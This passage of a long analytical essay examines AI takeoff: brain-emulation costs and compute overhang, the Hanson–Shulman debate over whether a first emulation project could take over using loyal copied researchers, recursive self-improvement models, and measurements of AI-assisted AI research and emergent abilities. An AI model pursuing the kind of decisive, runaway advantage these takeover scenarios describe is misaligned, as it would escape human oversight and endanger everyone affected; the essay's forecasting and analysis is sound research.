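| S-curve, data published in 2006 | 2064 | 20% | Computing 56%, brain model 35%, scanning 8% |
| S-curve, data published in 2001 | 2059 | 51% | Computing 32%, brain model 51%, scanning 17% |
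| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | None | Usually computing |

An overhang is therefore likely on one set of price data but rare if computing improves at its long-run average rate. Sandberg said that the model mostly combines his own guesses. It is mainly useful for showing which guesses matter, and the future price of computing matters most.

### Inputs that have changed since 2014

Scanning has become much cheaper. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, tracing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In 2025, a system called PATHFINDER made checking traced neurons 84 times faster on high-quality images. These advances make scanning less likely to be the last technology brain emulation needs, though mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of small animals.

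Memory now looks harder to supply than processing speed, which was all Sandberg counted because he thought storage would be sufficient many years earlier. The 2008 roadmap's lowest estimate for a human emulation was 10¹⁵ operations a second, which about 15 H100 chips could supply for $30 an hour. But its lowest estimate for storage, 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, would fill the fast memory of about 7,800 such chips. Memory has also improved more slowly than processing. El Capitan, a leading supercomputer in 2024, had about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory. The speed of connections between chips doubles only about every four years.

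Budgets have grown too. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need 20,000 H100s, which would cost $40,000 an hour to rent, or about $350 million a year. That is well within Sandberg's upper limit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has assembled a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could run between two and ten emulations by the memo's figures. If those figures are right, enough computing power for a first emulation already exists, but researchers still lack the scan and the cell model.

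That doesn't mean an overhang is certain, because a machine can be powerful enough and still be much too expensive. Suppose the cost starts at $40,000 an hour in 2026 and halves every two years, or every four if memory and connections hold it back:

| First emulation works in | Cost per hour, halving every two years | Cost per hour, halving every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
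| 2048 | $20 | $880 |
| 2068 | 2 cents | $28 |

The middle row is close to Schons's guess for the first human emulation, but that guess could be off by 20 years or more, so Hanson could be right that computing would be expensive or wrong by a factor of a thousand. The table also relies on one guess about how much detail an emulation needs. If it needs a thousand times more, every price in the first column would come about 20 years later.

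Brain emulations would spread more slowly if they arrived early, while computing was still expensive. The memo suggests that AI more capable than people might help produce a human emulation in as little as a year or so. If that happened soon, the first emulation would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run, unless the same AI also made computing much cheaper.

### Whether the first successful project could take over

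In his 2008 post "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson predicted how an emulation industry would begin. Investors would stay away while an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost a trillion dollars, because nobody able to direct that much money would believe in the project. Once such an attempt cost less than a billion, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from the failed groups' mistakes.

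Eventually one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson could think of few ways to emulate a brain, so he expected the closest rivals to use similar methods and doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then work on making the emulation cheaper. It would start selling when the price fell well below the wages of some profession, but regulators might take months or years to approve the product, and customers would need time to reorganise their work. Another firm might well reach the market first. The winner's shareholders could make trillions of dollars, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson saw no way for one group to take over.

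Carl Shulman, who later studied emulation as a visiting fellow at MIRI, replied Hanson had overlooked that the first project would use its own emulations to develop better ones. The project must hire scarce human experts until an emulated engineer costs less than a human one. It can then copy its best engineer as many times as its computers allow and set the copies to work on improving the technology.

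He described the process with three quantities. The project's knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years it has spent on the problem. Its hardware, h, stays fixed in the short run. Its efficiency, e(s), is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, which rises as the project learns. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s).

The equation implies that hardware sets only the pace of progress, so a project with ten times as much hardware goes through the same stages in a tenth of the time. This is a milder effect than Shulman's conclusion that too little hardware would slow progress to a crawl, while ten times as much would cause an explosion. Whether the improvements eventually run out depends on e(s), which nobody knows.

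The pace could still decide a race. If a project with 2,000 staff gained 200,000 equally good copies, it could do a year's research in less than four days, provided the copies divided the work perfectly and never had to wait for a test. In practice they would have to wait. Testing whether a shortcut leaves an emulation sane for a month requires running the emulation for a month of its own time, which takes six days at five times human speed.

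The number of copies depends on the price of running each one. According to the memo, the world should have AI chips equivalent to about 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At $40,000 an hour per emulation, all of those chips could run 5,000 emulations, and a project with 1 per cent of them could run 50, far fewer than its human staff. If better software cut the cost to $100 an hour, the same chips could run about two million. Shulman's army of researchers therefore needs only an emulation that costs about as much as an engineer, which is possible even without an overhang. An overhang would mean that the first emulation was already that cheap. Otherwise, rivals could have years to develop their own emulations while the cost fell.

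Hanson and Shulman also made different assumptions about people and institutions:

| | Hanson | Shulman |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Knowledge leaks as staff change jobs and firms deal with each other, which limits any lead | A determined project can keep its methods secret for at least a few months, which may be enough |
| Copying | Firms copy people who are sane and earn high wages, and the copies quarrel like anyone else | The project copies loyal experts, tests them thoroughly and regularly restores them from saved versions |
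| States | Governments regulate emulations as a product and leave firms in charge | Governments seize the technology, or develop it themselves |

How well a group could keep emulation technology secret depends partly on what kind of group it is. Firms in Silicon Valley accept that departing employees will take ideas with them, because they learn from their rivals in the same way. Wartime governments keep secrets better, though not perfectly. As Shulman noted, the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany but not from the Soviet Union, because some of its scientists were communists. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) pointed out that four years still separated the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, and that this would be a very long time for a project with emulations. Secrecy also depends on which component is completed last, since a group could hardly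 conceal 16,000 microscopes but might conceal the discovery of a rule about synapses.

Copying is the most speculative part of the dispute. Hanson doubted that a million copies of one person would cooperate much better than other people do, noting that even twins fight. Shulman proposed regularly resetting the copies to a saved state before their aims could drift. A reset would also erase whatever a copy had learned since that state was saved, so the project would need other ways to preserve its discoveries.

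Shulman (2010) went further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, arguing that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson replied in a later post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that emulations would already need property rights to protect them from copies of other people. He argued that extending those rights to copies of the same person would take little extra effort, leaving less reason to breed such strong devotion. Nobody has evidence about how a person would treat a million copies of herself.

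Hanson also objected on economic grounds that the leading project would have no special advantage in research. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $1 an hour to run and rents for $100. If the project uses the engineer itself, it gives up $100 of income, which is what a rival would pay to rent the same engineer. This argument holds only if the leader is willing to rent to its rivals. Shulman expected it to keep the emulations to itself for a while, because selling them would give away the secret that made them valuable. Renting out a million engineers would also push the price far below $100, so the leader would give up much less income by keeping them.

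Shulman's assumption about governments seems stronger than Hanson's. Emulations could put most of the population out of work and upset the military balance, and Shulman thought no American or Chinese president who understood this would leave them to a private firm. Hanson compared emulation to other technologies that win by lowering costs, and accused Shulman of assuming a war that need not happen. But a government doesn't have to expect a war to want control of something that could replace its workforce and its army. If computing power were the last requirement to be met, emulations would be expensive for years, and every major government would have time to see the danger. They could use that time to agree on inspections, as Shulman hoped, or to start the race that Miller feared.

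Hanson expected a disruptive transition even if nobody took over. Today's economy cannot grow much faster because factories can produce machines quickly but not people to use them, and emulations would remove that limit. *Brain emulation economies* (2015) predicts that the world economy would start doubling every month or faster in less than a decade. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. In his 2012 talk, Hanson said that people who owned land or shares could live comfortably on the returns, but nobody could survive on human wages. Anyone who owned neither would have less than ten years to find another source of income.

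## Whether general intelligence has a threshold

A brain emulation is finished when it behaves like the person it copies. Other kinds of AI have no original to match, and a system that falls short of a person may still be useful. If the value of such AI jumps at some point, the cause must lie in intelligence itself, competition between machines and people, or AI's effect on AI research.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that AI will probably cross critical thresholds. AI Impacts reviewed many of the same arguments and found none convincing, though it considers the question open.

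### Apes and humans

General intelligence has appeared once already, and Yudkowsky and Soares begin with that case:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. Ours are three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex.
2. Our ancestors' brains grew a little at a time, and at no point did they gain a special module for engineering.
3. People have travelled to the moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing remotely similar.
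4. Small changes in the brain therefore produced an enormous change in what its owners could do.
5. The same could happen with AI.

The gap looks especially abrupt because the species in between have died out. *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals made tools, used fire and lived across large parts of the world. They were slightly less capable than us, but they did well by the standards of their time.

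AI Impacts objects to using human evolution to predict how engineered intelligence will progress. Evolution favoured animals that could prosper physically and socially in the short term, and it is unclear that humans were better at this than earlier hominids by an unusual margin. Evolution did not select for the ability to design rockets. The group argues that if engineers had been breeding for human-like success, they could probably have got a somewhat worse version of it from a brain the size of a chimpanzee's, and it would then have improved as the brain grew.

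How reassuring this is depends on what AI developers train for. Companies train and test their systems on programming and mathematics, so they see weak versions of those abilities early. But systems also gain abilities that developers didn't aim for. For example, networks trained only to predict text turned out to be able to translate. An ability that nobody is testing or training for could go unnoticed for a long time, as the ability to do science did in apes.

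Another explanation of the gap is culture. People much like us lived for roughly 300,000 years before anyone reached the moon, and for most of that time they did not farm. In the debates that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson attributed much of the gap to people's ability to keep and share what others had worked out. AI Impacts also doubts that individual cleverness explains our success, and suggests that language made groups more intelligent.

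However, culture can have its own threshold. Suppose each generation passes on a share p of what it knows and adds one unit of new knowledge. The total settles at 1/(1 − p) units, which is 10 if p is 0.9 and 100 if p is 0.99. If nothing is lost, the total grows without limit. A species that became slightly better at teaching could therefore end up knowing ten times as much, though only after many generations. The same formula describes how Fermi's unfinished pile amplified its neutrons. If Hanson is right about culture, there is still a threshold, but it is in the group's ability to pass on knowledge rather than in the individual brain.

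AI may already be past that threshold, because developers train it on the written record of human culture. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI systems have had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start, so none of these is guaranteed to be a threshold for AI. But they add that the human threshold may have depended on several abilities, each of which had to be good enough, and that AI may still lack one that our ancestors had.

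They also point out that AI can grow much faster than brains did. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is more than a thousandfold increase in four years, equivalent to repeating the increase in size from a chimpanzee's brain to ours between five and six times, or once every eight or nine months. Parameters are not brain cells, so the comparison is loose, and it supports both sides. If size is what counts, AI can go from ape level to human level in less than a year, but it also grew that much five times in a row without a runaway increase in ability.

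AI Impacts would have expected the second result. If extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers will use as much as they can afford at every stage, so they won't discover at the last moment that they could have cheaply enlarged their systems earlier.

### A missing piece or a single algorithm

Intelligence might come from one fairly simple method. Researchers find simple things in very few steps, so each step toward a simple but valuable method would bring a great deal of progress. AI Impacts gives three reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple. Evolution found it relatively quickly. The mental moves needed to play Go may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. And deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may already be the right method and need only adjustment and more hardware.

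The group replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. Anyone who expects a jump for this reason has to show that intelligence is unusually simple for an invention and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps, and nobody has shown either.

Supplying a missing piece could cause a jump even if intelligence is complicated. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory or an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back, and that something may "click" once developers fix the problem. As in Kremer's theory of production, fixing the one bad component could double the value of the whole.

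But a missing piece makes an arrival abrupt only if it has no substitute, even a crude one, and crude substitutes often exist. For example, an office worker who forgot everything overnight could still do many jobs that take less than a day if she kept good notes. AI agents already keep such notes in files. A proper memory would therefore improve a system that was already useful, and the size of the improvement would depend on how much work is impossible with notes alone.

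Hanson doubts that intelligence has many big pieces to find. In 2008 he listed factors that determine how far the best firm in a competition gets ahead of the others. One was "lumpy design", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones.

Suppose, for example, that every firm gets each design choice right half the time, and a product's quality is the number of right choices. If there are four choices, each right one adds a quarter of the maximum quality, and one firm in 16 gets them all right, making its product twice as good as the average. If there are 10,000 choices, each right one adds only a ten-thousandth of the maximum, and about 95 per cent of firms finish within 2 per cent of the average.

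Hanson's list also included information leaks, which let the other firms copy the best one. He thought leaks explained why farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations, such as our form of life, which seems to have wiped out every alternative on Earth. A lumpy discovery that leaks within weeks would still surprise the world, but it would not keep one group far ahead for long.

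### What large trained models suggest

In 2008, Hanson also praised Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a database by hand since the 1980s. He thought an AI would need a vast store of knowledge.

Today's leading models come from applying one general learning method to an enormous amount of text and other data, rather than from anything like Cyc. The resulting systems can translate, write programs and prove theorems. People who believe in a single algorithm can point out that developers had to design few of these abilities separately. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson.

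Someone on Hanson's side would answer that the method is worth little without the data. A large model's parameters are learned from the writing of millions of people, which is the vast store of knowledge Hanson thought AI would need, though it was acquired in a different way. The builders were also large companies with huge computing budgets, and several have stayed fairly close in capability, so they look more like Hanson's community of toolmakers than Yudkowsky's small team in a basement.

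Both readings seem partly right. The learning method is simpler than Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc would suggest, but it needs far more knowledge and computing than someone with a brilliant insight could supply from a basement. The need for data and computing matters more to whether there is a threshold, because developers can add both gradually. AI Impacts argued before large language models appeared that if researchers already have the one algorithm, they mostly need to accumulate hardware, which we would normally expect to bring continuous progress.

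This reasoning fails if the current method can't reach human-level AI. Byrnes expects a more brain-like method to overtake it, and early versions of that method might be unimpressive. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI may need only another three- or fourfold increase in size, or it may need an entirely new design and ten years of research.

They also warn against taking comfort from technical charts. The transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots, was introduced in 2017. On some graphs it beats its rivals by only a modest margin, yet AI became far more useful in practice.

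### Competition with people

The value of AI might jump even if there is nothing special about the nature of intelligence. People do most of the world's intellectual work, so a machine slightly worse than people may find few buyers, while one slightly better could replace them everywhere. Few inventions overtake something as common and important as human beings. AI Impacts includes this argument because it would explain why AI should jump in value when most technologies don't.

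Suppose a machine does a job exactly as well as a worker who earns $30 an hour. If the machine costs $31 an hour, the employer saves nothing by using it, and if it costs $29, the employer saves a dollar an hour. The employer might replace the whole staff the week the machine becomes cheaper than the workers, but the gain to the business is small at first and grows as the machine's price falls.

The gain is sudden if the machine is already cheap when it becomes good enough. Suppose it costs 30 cents an hour and could replace a worker paid $30 an hour, but makes slightly too many mistakes to be relied on. Once its error rate is acceptable, each hour of its work saves $29.70.

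AI could well be cheap to run at that moment, because training a model usually takes far more computing than running one. If training takes 10²⁶ operations over three months, and each copy of the finished model uses 10¹⁵ operations a second, the computers that trained it can run nearly 13,000 copies at once. Training therefore creates a computing overhang like the one that emulations might produce.

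AI Impacts thinks the argument from copying is confused, because all software is easy to copy. A better audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore only enlarge a jump that already exists. This is right if the previous model was already doing the job. But if the previous model was just short of being good enough, nobody was using it for that job, and a small improvement then lets thousands of copies start doing it.

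The better objection is that people and tasks differ too much for there to be a single human level. If jobs required anything from 50 to 150 points of ability, spread evenly, an AI that gained 10 points a year would become able to do another tenth of all jobs each year for ten years. If jobs required only 95 to 105 points, the same AI would go from being able to do none of them to all of them in one year. AI Impacts thinks the human range is wide, but says it would reconsider if evidence showed a very narrow range in some ability that matters everywhere.

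The range of human skill in chess was wide compared with the speed of progress, so programs took thirty years to get from entering amateur tournaments, in 1967, to beating the world champion in a match. Whether other kinds of work will take as long depends on how fast AI is improving when it reaches them. Many jobs also combine tasks of different difficulty, so machines can do some while people do the rest.

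The argument works best when rivals compete for a single prize. A trading program that reacts slightly before every other trader can take nearly all of the profit that the runner-up would otherwise have made. Similarly, an attacker needs to be only slightly better than a network's defenders to get in. The argument is weaker for ordinary employment, where the second-best worker can usually still earn a living.

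### AI that improves AI

People have used their intelligence to improve almost everything except their own brains. An AI that can do AI research would help to make its own successor, which would be better at that research. According to AI Impacts, this feedback could begin well before anyone regards AI as generally human-level, because the AI would need to match people only at some tasks, such as AI development.

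A simple equation shows what the feedback could do:

dC/dt = k × C^r.

C is the capability of the best AI, k sets the pace, and r measures how strongly capability speeds up further progress. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Suppose C starts at 1 and is growing by 10 per cent a year:

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5 years |
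| 2nd | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 3rd | 16.6 years | 6.9 years | 15 months |
| 4th | 23.4 years | 6.9 years | 7.5 months |
| 10th | 187 years | 6.9 years | 3.6 days |

When r is below 1, AI still helps to improve AI, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and capability in the equation becomes infinite after 1/((r − 1)k) years, which is ten years in the last column. That can't really happen, because long before then researchers would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments, or there would be nothing left to improve.

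The value of r depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does research faster, but researchers make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the speed of research. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and r is about 1.4. If it needs three times as much, it takes one and a half times as long, and r is about 0.4.

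Hanson expects feedback to fade because it usually has in the past. Tools often help to improve one another, and in 2008 he called the most favourable cases "storms" of mutual improvement. He wrote that these storms usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have had enough lasting effect to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

Yudkowsky answered that the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and the advantage that early winners accumulate explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's computer tools had not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AI would have more of this cumulative advantage than a human team with good tools. The equation expresses their dispute as a disagreement about the value of r, but doesn't settle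 it. Hanson's storms behave as if r were below 1 or soon fell below it, while Yudkowsky expects r to stay above 1 for long enough to matter.

Yudkowsky is most confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, with access to its own code, could improve itself into something far beyond people. He thinks a less capable system might also do so, but he is less confident the further below that level it is.

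### Acceleration without a threshold

The equation gives capability at each date, but not how useful each level of capability is, so it does not describe a threshold effect even when r is 2. If usefulness rises in proportion to capability, an AI with half the capability of another is half as useful.

To someone outside the laboratory, though, the two could look the same once capability doubles faster than other people can notice and respond. In the example with r at 2, capability reaches 50 only five weeks before it reaches 100. The weaker version would be very useful, but hardly anyone would have time to buy it, study it or regulate it before the stronger one arrived. If the company also released a new model only every six months, a model with capability 100 would follow one at about 17. Customers would see a sixfold jump, although the engineers had seen every step in between.

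Feedback can also produce a real threshold, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that feedback loops are a common cause of threshold effects. For example, if an improvement in method raised r from slightly below 1 to slightly above it, nothing dramatic would happen that day, but the long-run course would be completely different. The multiplication factor in a nuclear pile works similarly.

A sharper threshold may appear as people drop out of the work. Suppose AI does half the work of AI research instantly and people do the other half at their usual speed. Research then goes at most twice as fast. If AI does 90 per cent, the limit is ten times the old speed, and if it does 99 per cent, a hundred times. The last few tasks that need a person could therefore hold back the whole process, and automating them could speed it up a great deal all at once. A laboratory would see this coming if it measured the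 share of work that people still did. Even with all of that work automated, waiting for experiments to run would limit the gain.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have started to publish measurements of this feedback. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out on 18 November, covers how the company's researchers use AI agents and what the agents get done. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

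| Work handed to agents | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August to mid-October | 25% |

The success rates, all OpenAI's estimates, at least doubled in seven months. But the company cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to the agents, so the rise doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. Researchers who have learned which tasks the agents fail at will stop assigning them, and success rates will go up. More confident researchers may assign harder tasks, which would lower success rates.

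Even within one company's research, agents are three times as successful at monitoring as at writing code, which supports AI Impacts' objection to the idea of a single human level. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff. Taken literally, the computing figure means that the agents are worth as much as a 43 per cent increase in computing power. The staff figure means that six people with agents are worth at least ten without them, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the gain is substantial without being runaway.

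The researchers' use of agents is rising quickly. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up 62 per cent from September, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, about double September's figure. However, some of the increase comes from a move to more expensive models, and spending measures research inputs rather than results.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

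At the end of November, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different when he told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), which covered the interview, uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, which is much less than an AI that does all this alone.

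Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow down unless researchers got more help every year. AI could be providing that help, which would make it a major reason for the company's progress even if the overall pace stayed the same. But executives have commercial reasons to talk up their products, and the October report was a formal assessment of risk, so the report deserves more weight on whether progress has sped up.

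Google DeepMind has set two warning levels for AI's effect on AI research, one for AI that automates the research and one for AI that accelerates it. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, notes that the company lists neither level as reached for Gemini 4 Argon. It estimates a roughly 31 per cent chance that the company will report reaching one before the end of 2027.

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) describes a widespread belief among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists that AI will cause a fast takeoff as it gets better at improving itself. Naam, a futurist and novelist, is sceptical, and his question is a fair one for anyone who thinks the explosion has already begun.

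The lack of an explosion so far provides little evidence about r, however. Suppose again that capability starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year. After ten years it has reached 2.6 if r is 0.9, 2.7 if r is 1, and 2.9 if r is 1.1. Few measures of AI are accurate enough to tell these apart. After fifty years it has reached 58, 148 or 1,024 respectively, and in the last case it reaches infinity after a century. A faster start would shorten all these times, but the early figures would be just as hard to distinguish.

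Better measurements would help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that most existing data come from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. They propose measuring both the automation and its effects, including whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety and whether people can still oversee the work. Estimating r would also require knowing how fast a laboratory would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

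### A dozen possible thresholds

Yudkowsky and Soares's case does not depend on any one of these arguments. They write that, for all anyone knows, there are a dozen factors that could turn out to be the missing piece and let one company's AI pull away from the rest. If there were twelve, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of causing a jump, the chance of at least one jump would be 72 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it would be 22 per cent.

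This is a reasonable answer to AI Impacts, which considers each argument separately, finds it too weak to overcome the low historical rate of jumps, and stays close to that rate. Several weak arguments can together justify a higher estimate, but these arguments are not independent. If Hanson is right that ability comes from thousands of small parts, then most of the candidates for a missing piece are wrong for the same reason, and the total chance is much lower than the multiplication suggests. The feedback argument would still hold, since a system made of many small parts can help to improve itself.

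Yudkowsky and Soares's case also relies less on thresholds than one might expect. They think that anyone who builds an AI far more capable than people will cause everyone's death, whether AI gets there quickly or slowly. They raise thresholds as a reason to act soon. They compare someone who waits until AI is slightly better than every person at every mental task to someone who watches early hominids make fire and asks to be woken when they are halfway to the moon.

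Their advice about timing doesn't require a threshold either. In the example where r is 2, someone who waits for capability to grow tenfold before acting has only one of the ten years left.

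## Steady progress and sudden success in AI systems

Anyone who plans to act once AI looks dangerous is relying on weaker versions appearing first. Since 2019, companies have trained enough language models for researchers to check whether abilities grow gradually or appear suddenly from one model to the next. Researchers have found both patterns, sometimes for the same models on the same task.

### Emergent abilities

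*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it, and gives dozens of examples. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family got almost no simple arithmetic right until their training used about 2 × 10²² operations, when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as many operations.

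Test scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times as much training.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from how the tests were scored. An arithmetic test usually counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. If a model has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting each of five digits right, it gets 3 per cent of answers right. At 80 per cent per digit it gets 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it gets 77 per cent. The average number of wrong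 digits falls gradually over the same range, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

They tested this explanation in three ways:

1. They gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, then scored the same answers twice. The share of perfect answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. They also wrote more questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.
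2. They went through BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Of its 39 preferred scoring methods, at most five showed any sign of emergence. Two methods accounted for over 92 per cent of the cases that others had listed by hand, and both mark an answer simply right or wrong. When the team rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.
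3. They made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly, though nobody had reported this before, by choosing scoring rules with a sharp cut-off.

The models were also far apart in size. Schaeffer and his colleagues could query four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. An ability that grew gradually between those two sizes would look like a jump.

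Wei and his colleagues had warned that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that models assigned increasing probability to the correct answer while their scores stayed flat. But they could not predict from this the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

Later work has found jumps that remain when performance is scored on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares scores on two sets of exam questions with training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain point, then climbed. Two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, began to improve at about the same loss.

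Luck may explain some cases of sudden success. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting points. Some copies learned to add numbers longer than those they had practised on and others did not, with few in between, even on a continuous score based on each answer's worst digit. The chance that a copy would learn changed gradually with model size. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so whether that model has a particular ability could depend partly on luck.

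*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them. That seems fair. Schaeffer and his colleagues were right about many of the best-known examples, and anyone who reports a jump should check whether it also appears on a continuous score.

### When an almost correct answer is worth nothing

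A jump in performance that comes entirely from the scoring can still matter to the system's users. Many jobs include tasks where an almost correct result counts as a failure. For example, a payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit goes to the wrong person. For such tasks, all-or-nothing scoring closely reflects how useful the result is, and the number of wrong digits mainly interests engineers.

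Google DeepMind researchers write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that people often care about the strict score in the end, and that it isn't clear anyone can predict it from the more lenient one. They also suspect that researchers tend to find the smooth measure after they have seen the jump, as Schaeffer's team did when they rescored tests on which scores were already known to jump. Christiano's proposed graphs of AI progress face the same difficulty.

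The all-or-nothing rule matters less when answers are easy to check. If a model proves a theorem on one attempt in a hundred, and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts will include at least one success more than 99 per cent of the time. A program that checks formal proofs, such as Lean, can then identify a correct one. A bank can't send a payment 500 times and keep only the correct attempt. A model might therefore be useful to mathematicians long before it is reliable enough for a bank to use for payments.

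### Indices, task lengths and forecasting contests

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index of general capability. The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best models have gained about 14 points a year, almost in a straight line.

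The biggest step between one record-holder and the next was 6 points, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to o1 that December. This put o1 about 8 points above the old trend, or about 16 months ahead of it. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate discontinuity, which requires a lead of ten years. But that standard is hard to meet in AI. Ten years of progress at the old rate would be more than 60 points, nearly the whole gap between a small model from early 2023 and the best model of June 2026.

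The lasting change was that the pace of progress more than doubled. This fits Grace's observation that jumps in a technology tend to coincide with changes in its rate of progress. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check than those in programming and mathematics.

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's own index had also risen at a steady rate, though the company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed the higher score to more computing power and more investment by the organisation.

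These indices would look fairly smooth even if every ability arrived in a jump. Suppose an index averages 50 tests, and models go from zero to full marks on each test within a month. If they master a different test each month, the index rises by 2 per cent of its range every month for just over four years. A steady index therefore shows that abilities don't all arrive together, but it is weak evidence about whether any one of them arrives gradually or suddenly.

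METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures something easier to picture. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task it would complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data:

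| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

In three months, the 50 per cent horizon grew almost two and a half times, while the 80 per cent horizon grew by less than half. Someone who needs work done reliably would have noticed a much smaller improvement than the headline figure indicates. It could also be noise, since the 95 per cent range for the 12-hour figure runs from about 5 hours to 61.

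METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the method. For example, extending its fitted curves gives 47 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5 and 19 seconds for Opus 4.6, as if the newer model were less reliable. METR expects the true figure to follow a trend similar to those at lower success rates. That may be right, but nobody has a good measure of how fast AI is approaching the threshold for jobs that tolerate one failure in a hundred.

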